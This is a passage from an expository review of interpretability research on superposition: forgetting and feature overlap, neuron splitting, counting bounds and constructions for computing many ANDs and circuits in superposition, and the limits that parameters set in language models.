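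Simulations with five tasks in sequence agreed with this. Forgetting was worst when every feature was active in every task but each task needed only its own features, and it grew with the number of readouts. It was much milder when the tasks activated separate sets of features. Adding layers before the features made forgetting worse, and some occurred even when the tasks activated separate sets, because features in a deep network share the weights of earlier layers. Weight decay can also make features fade when a new task doesn't use them, however much room the network has.

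Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, two at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several versions of a network. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as the network learned later ones. In the layer before the output, the features faded, but the overlap between the most important ones stayed about the same, so crowding wasn't the main cause in this arrangement. Overlap was higher when the network chose among all the classes at once. When the researchers built new output layers to match the changed directions, accuracy recovered for the first pair but only marginally for the others, so misreading wasn't the main cause either. The experiment was small, and crosscoders recover features only approximately.

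Overlap seems to do most harm to features that are already weak. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from a different set of known features for each task, and trained a network that had to compress those features into a few dimensions. They mixed stored examples from old tasks into the training. They measured each feature's strength by the length of its vector, and its superposition by how far the other features' vectors extended along its direction.

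Superposition generally rose as tasks accumulated, with a brief dip at the start of each task. Rarer features overlapped more, but this didn't always make the network forget them. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest, while strong features largely kept their strength even when they shared directions. These results suggest that a layer could add new features with little harm to its strong ones but still lose some of its weak ones.

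Wasilewski and colleagues measured forgetting as a loss of strength rather than accuracy, so a direction that has become shorter may still be long enough to read. They fitted an equation to the training records to relate strength, overlap and forgetting. Some of its terms changed from run to run, though the main pattern stayed the same.

### More neurons without more weights

If features interfere because they share neurons, giving a network more neurons should help even when the number of weights stays the same. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained small networks almost to convergence and then split each neuron into two or four. Each new neuron kept a different part of the original's incoming weights. Because each one also needed a copy of the outgoing weights, the researchers deleted the smallest weights until the number of nonzero weights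 was the same as before. They then gave the split and unsplit networks the same amount of further training.

In one task, a network had to decide whether its inputs satisfied at least one of eight clauses, each requiring four particular inputs to be on. An ordinary network with eight neurons got 78.7% of the answers right. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the researchers divided the inputs at random.

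Random splitting works because it separates clauses more often than it breaks up every copy of a clause. A new neuron receives two whole clauses only if all eight of their inputs fall in its half, which has about a 1 in 256 chance when there are many inputs. With twice as many neurons, the expected number of such collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was. But a random split can also leave a clause without any neuron that receives all four of its inputs. For 32 inputs and eight original neurons, this happens to a given clause about 43% of the time, which may be why random splitting helped less.

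The unsplit network had enough neurons for this task, though. Eight neurons are enough for eight clauses, since each neuron can add up the four inputs of one clause and use a negative bias to stay off unless all four are on. Training didn't find that solution. Splitting made a good solution easier to find, and keeping each clause's inputs together also gave the network information about which inputs belonged to the same clause.

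A real shortage is more plausible in the image experiments, where a layer of a few neurons had to separate 100 classes of photographs. The inputs were fixed features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model. The table shows accuracy with random splitting.

| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
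| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

With 128 neurons the gain almost disappeared, so interference between features was no longer limiting accuracy. Kong and colleagues also varied the number of classes. A layer of ten neurons was nearly large enough for 40 classes, where random splitting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, but far too small for 100 classes, where it raised accuracy by 5.9 points.

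## Whether room to store features is room to compute with them

A layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold billions of nearly perpendicular directions, but a direction is useful only if some weights write a feature there and others read it. Suppose a network already represents "the text is in French" and "the text is about law", and a later layer needs "the text is a French legal document". A direction for the new feature is easy to find, but the network also has to compute the feature, switching it on exactly when both old features are on. That takes parameters, and the number of parameters grows much more slowly with width than the number of available directions.

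### What it takes to specify a computation

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the room needed to store features with the room needed to compute with them, for a simple family of tasks. The input is a list of d features, each on or off, with at most two on at a time. Each task specifies an ordered list of d′ pairs of inputs, and the network must output the AND of each pair, which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The inputs share dimensions with one another, as do the outputs.

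With two inputs on, at most one of the ANDs is true, so the earlier packing result guarantees that about 16 log d′ dimensions are enough to store the results and read each one with an error below ½.

The cost of computing them follows from a counting argument:

1. Fix the architecture, so that only the parameters determine which task the network performs.
2. If the parameters take up B bits in total, they have at most 2ᴮ different settings, so the architecture can perform at most 2ᴮ different tasks.
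3. The same d′ pairs can come in d′! different orders, and each order is a different task.
4. An architecture that can perform all of them therefore needs at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is roughly d′(log₂ d′ − 1.44).

| Number of ANDs | Dimensions enough to store the results | Bits needed to specify the task | Width of one square matrix with that many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 220 | 18.5 million | 3,000 |
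| 1 billion | 330 | 28.5 billion | 119,000 |
| 1 trillion | 440 | 38.4 trillion | 4.4 million |

The last column assumes 2 bits per parameter, the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts. At 16 bits per parameter, the widths would be about a third as large but would grow just as fast. A network with a fixed number of m × m matrices and a fixed precision holds on the order of m² bits, so it can perform every task in the family only if d′ is at most on the order of m²/log m. Doubling the width roughly quadruples this limit but squares the number of features the layer can store.

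Allowing the network some wrong answers does not greatly reduce the number of bits it needs. Adler and Shavit test it on d′ inputs, one for each pair, with only that pair switched on. They select orders that differ from one another on so many of these inputs that the network's answers identify its intended order even when some are wrong. If 10% of the answers may be wrong, a million ANDs still require about 14.5 million bits. The choice of test inputs matters because 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, of which only a million are computed, so a network that always outputs zero would be right on 98% of all inputs with two features on.

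The bound applies to the family of tasks, not to each task in it. A task such as "AND each odd-numbered input with the next one" has a very short description, and a specialised network could perform it with far fewer bits. A trained language model also computes one particular function. Adler and Shavit suggest that a similar argument might apply to language models if training on differently shuffled texts reliably gave different functions, but they don't prove this. They also treat the bound as a limit on pruning and distillation. Shi and colleagues object that this requires showing that the model's task meets the proof's conditions, and a pruned model only has to preserve one function.

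Part of the bound comes from requiring the outputs in a particular order. If a network can output the right set of ANDs in any order, the bound is weaker, and it disappears when the set contains every possible pair, because there is only one such set.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit, with a width on the order of √d′ log d′. It assigns each AND a random group of neurons, sends both inputs to that group, and uses a bias that keeps the neurons off unless both inputs are on. Inputs that take part in very many ANDs need a different scheme, because their groups would overlap too much. With v active inputs, the width grows by a factor on the order of v·2ᵛ log d, and v·2ᵛ alone is 10,240 when v is 10.

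### Computing every pair with random neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers the task of computing the AND of every pair of d features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is the AND of x₁ and x₂. With 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

Their construction connects each neuron to a random selection of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are on. One reads the AND of a pair of inputs by averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

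Suppose each of 10,000 neurons connects to each of the 1,000 inputs with probability 0.1. Any two inputs then share about 100 neurons. If three inputs are on, the average readings are as follows.

| Members of the pair that are on | Other inputs that are on | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.1 |
| one | 2 | 0.2 |
| neither | 3 | 0.03 |

Only the first reading should count as a yes, and a threshold of ½ separates it from the others. Because each reading is an average over about 100 neurons, it is rarely far from these values, and fewer than one in ten million would fall on the wrong side of the threshold. So 10,000 neurons compute half a million ANDs, about 50 per neuron.

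Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed tolerance, the required width grows only as a power of log d. This result concerns very large d. Their proof uses the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. If the inputs themselves are in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √d.

Both widths are far below Adler and Shavit's limit, which would grow slightly faster than d for all pairs. The results don't conflict, because computing all pairs is a single fixed task. The same layer works for every order of the outputs, and only the readouts specify the order. In the example, the layer has about a million connections, whereas a full set of readouts would need about 50 million, roughly 100 for each AND. A later layer needs weights to read any AND it uses, and those weights count towards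 the network's parameters.

Hänni and colleagues prove that one can also read the AND of every pair of inputs from an untrained layer, provided it is sufficiently wide and has random, normally distributed weights and no bias. For each pair, the readout adds the activations of the neurons where the two inputs' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. When both inputs are on, weights of the same sign give sums of larger magnitude, so the two groups of neurons differ in their average activation. When at most one input is on, the groups have the same average, so the readout stays close to zero.

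Decoding a feature from a layer is weak evidence that the network uses it. A researcher could find half a million decodable features in a random layer, none of which affect anything the network computes later. Hänni and colleagues make the same point about sparse autoencoders, which may find some features that play no part in the network's computation. A count of decodable features can therefore overstate how much of a network's capacity is in use.

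Errors in reading features also build up when each layer computes with the previous layer's results. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that clean up these errors. For a fixed number of active features, a network of width m can then imitate a many-layered logical circuit of width about m^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Their analysis covers only on-or-off features, few of which are active at once.

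### Packing many small networks into one

Real computations are usually more complicated than a single AND. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) ask how many small networks, or circuits, fit into a larger one if only a few are active on any input. They conclude that the large network needs roughly as many parameters as all the circuits combined, multiplied by the number active at once. The number of parameters, not the number of neurons, therefore limits how many circuits fit. They expect other constructions to face a similar limit, because the large network's parameters have to specify what every circuit does.

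Their calculation of how errors spread over several layers was wrong. The sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), corrects it with a different construction, which copies each neuron of a circuit onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies to recover its activation. Any two circuits share at most one of the neurons assigned to corresponding positions, which limits how much either can disturb the other.

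Let the large network have m neurons per layer and each of T circuits have r, with z circuits active at a time. In the first layer, active circuits leak into inactive ones, with an average squared error of about zr/m. From the second layer on, some of that leakage returns to the active circuits through the weights of the inactive ones. An inactive circuit has no activity of its own, but its weights are still there. The average squared error in an active circuit at layer l is therefore about

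(l − 1)zTr²/m²,

which grows with the total number of circuits, including the ones that aren't in use. Keeping even the worst errors small limits T to about

m²/(z²r²),

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of circuits' worth of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with m.

This limit depends on the ReLU. If a neuron belongs only to inactive circuits, its input is zero or negative, so small errors don't switch it on and can't pass through it. Without this suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tr/m) per layer, which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network.

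*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the construction with weights set by hand. Each circuit has four neurons per layer. Two hold a point in the plane, which the circuit rotates by a fixed angle in every layer, and the other two indicate whether the circuit is on. The large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and contains 557 circuits, which would need 2,228 neurons per layer if they didn't share any.

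With one circuit active, the average circuit beat guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations. With more active, it beat it for only the first three. All 557 circuits, however, beat it for only two rotations when one circuit was active, and for one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Once the errors were large enough to switch on neurons belonging to inactive circuits, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others.

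Without constants and logarithmic factors, the formula m²/r² would allow 62,500 circuits at this size. In a discussion below the post, one of its authors says that the theory works when T(r/m)² is below 0.004. At a width of 1,000, that means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without sharing any neurons. If the same threshold held at a width of 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 circuits by sharing neurons, compared with 2,500 without sharing. A method designed for the rotation circuits could also pack them more efficiently.

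A network can avoid errors if only one circuit is active at a time. *Ping pong computation in superposition* divides each layer into blocks of neurons and assigns a pair of blocks to each circuit. The data move back and forth between the two blocks, while a large negative bias switches off all the others. Each pair has its own weights, so the number of circuits can grow with the square of the number of blocks. The network needs some extra width to track which pair is in use, and extra layers to load the input and return the output. The construction doesn't directly extend to several circuits active at once.

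### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Those constructions show what weights could do, but not whether training finds such weights. A dispute about this has centred on a toy network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, from the decomposition experiments of Braun and colleagues. The inputs are rarely active, and each one also reaches the output directly, through a connection that bypasses the neurons. The network's loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50, which suggested that it computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

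Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. As Shi and colleagues explain, the network represents its inputs along random directions that overlap slightly, so the bypass adds a little of each input to the outputs for the others. Written in terms of the inputs f, the neurons' task is equivalent to fitting

y = ReLU(f) + Mf,

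where the matrix M contains the overlaps. A network can lower its loss by fitting part of the linear term Mf without computing any additional ReLU functions.

The experiments support this explanation. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the simple network disappeared, even when they started from a network trained with the mixing term and trained it further. As they increased the size of the term, the advantage rose to a peak and then declined. The directions that the trained neurons read and wrote lay mostly among the 50 leading eigenvectors of M. However, these results came from single runs. A network built by hand on the same principle also reproduced the general pattern but not the full improvement in loss. The mixing term therefore seems necessary for the advantage, but exactly how the network uses it is still unclear.

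Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass, which also removed the mixing term, and then changed the loss. The network computed only half of the 100 functions when trained with squared error, but computed all of them about equally well, though imperfectly, when trained with the fourth power of the error.

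The exponent can change which solution has the lower loss. Suppose a network can either get half of its outputs exactly right and the other half wrong by 1, or get all of them wrong by 0.8. The average squared error is 0.50 for the first option and 0.64 for the second, so squared error favours ignoring half of the functions. The average fourth power of the error is 0.50 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so it favours sharing. Every exponent that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried between 2.5 and 8 led to sharing.

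The network trained with the fourth power uses a group of five to seven neurons for each feature. The groups overlap, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of them. An active feature switches on its group, and the output weights identify the feature from that group. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second feature's. They also rebuilt the network from the list of groups and only three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's group, another for the rest, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 13% higher than the trained network's, while the loss of a network that ignored half of the features was 28 times as high.

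This is good evidence that training can produce shared computation, at least in a single layer on a simple task. The groups resemble the random selections of Hänni and colleagues, but the network computes graded values and has no later layers for errors to spread to. Its outputs are also too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking every output reduces the interference from active features.

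The result also shows that a network with enough neurons to share among all its functions can still fail to compute half of those functions because of the loss function used in training. In the storage models of Elhage and colleagues, squared error was enough to produce sharing.

Training can also find solutions quite different from the theoretical ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a small network trained on the all-pairs AND task, whereas the constructions above connect each neuron to only a few inputs. One reason may be that a single layer doesn't have to stop noise from spreading. In early experiments mentioned in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks learned sparse connections only when noise was added to their inputs, as inputs to a later layer would be noisy.

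### When parameters run out first

A language model with several billion parameters typically has layers with about 4,096 dimensions. By the packing guarantee, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can store more than 10¹⁰⁰ features if at most one is active at a time and an error of ½ is acceptable. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, or 33.6 million bits at 2 bits each. By the counting argument, those bits can specify at most about 1.7 million ANDs in an arbitrary order. Each AND takes about 19 bits, or ten parameters, so the matrix would run out of parameters long before the layer ran out of directions.

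A feature that follows a general rule can need much less than this. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that language models save capacity this way when they memorise facts. The Eiffel Tower and the capital of France both lead to the answer "Paris", so they can share the neurons that produce it instead of having separate circuits. Bushnaq adds in the post that, in early attempts to decompose GPT-2 small, a layer rarely seemed to have more simple components than neurons. He doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. Even if he is right, each circuit in use may need many parameters.

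A network can also run out of neurons before it runs out of parameters. Kong and colleagues, for example, improved very narrow layers by splitting their neurons without adding weights.
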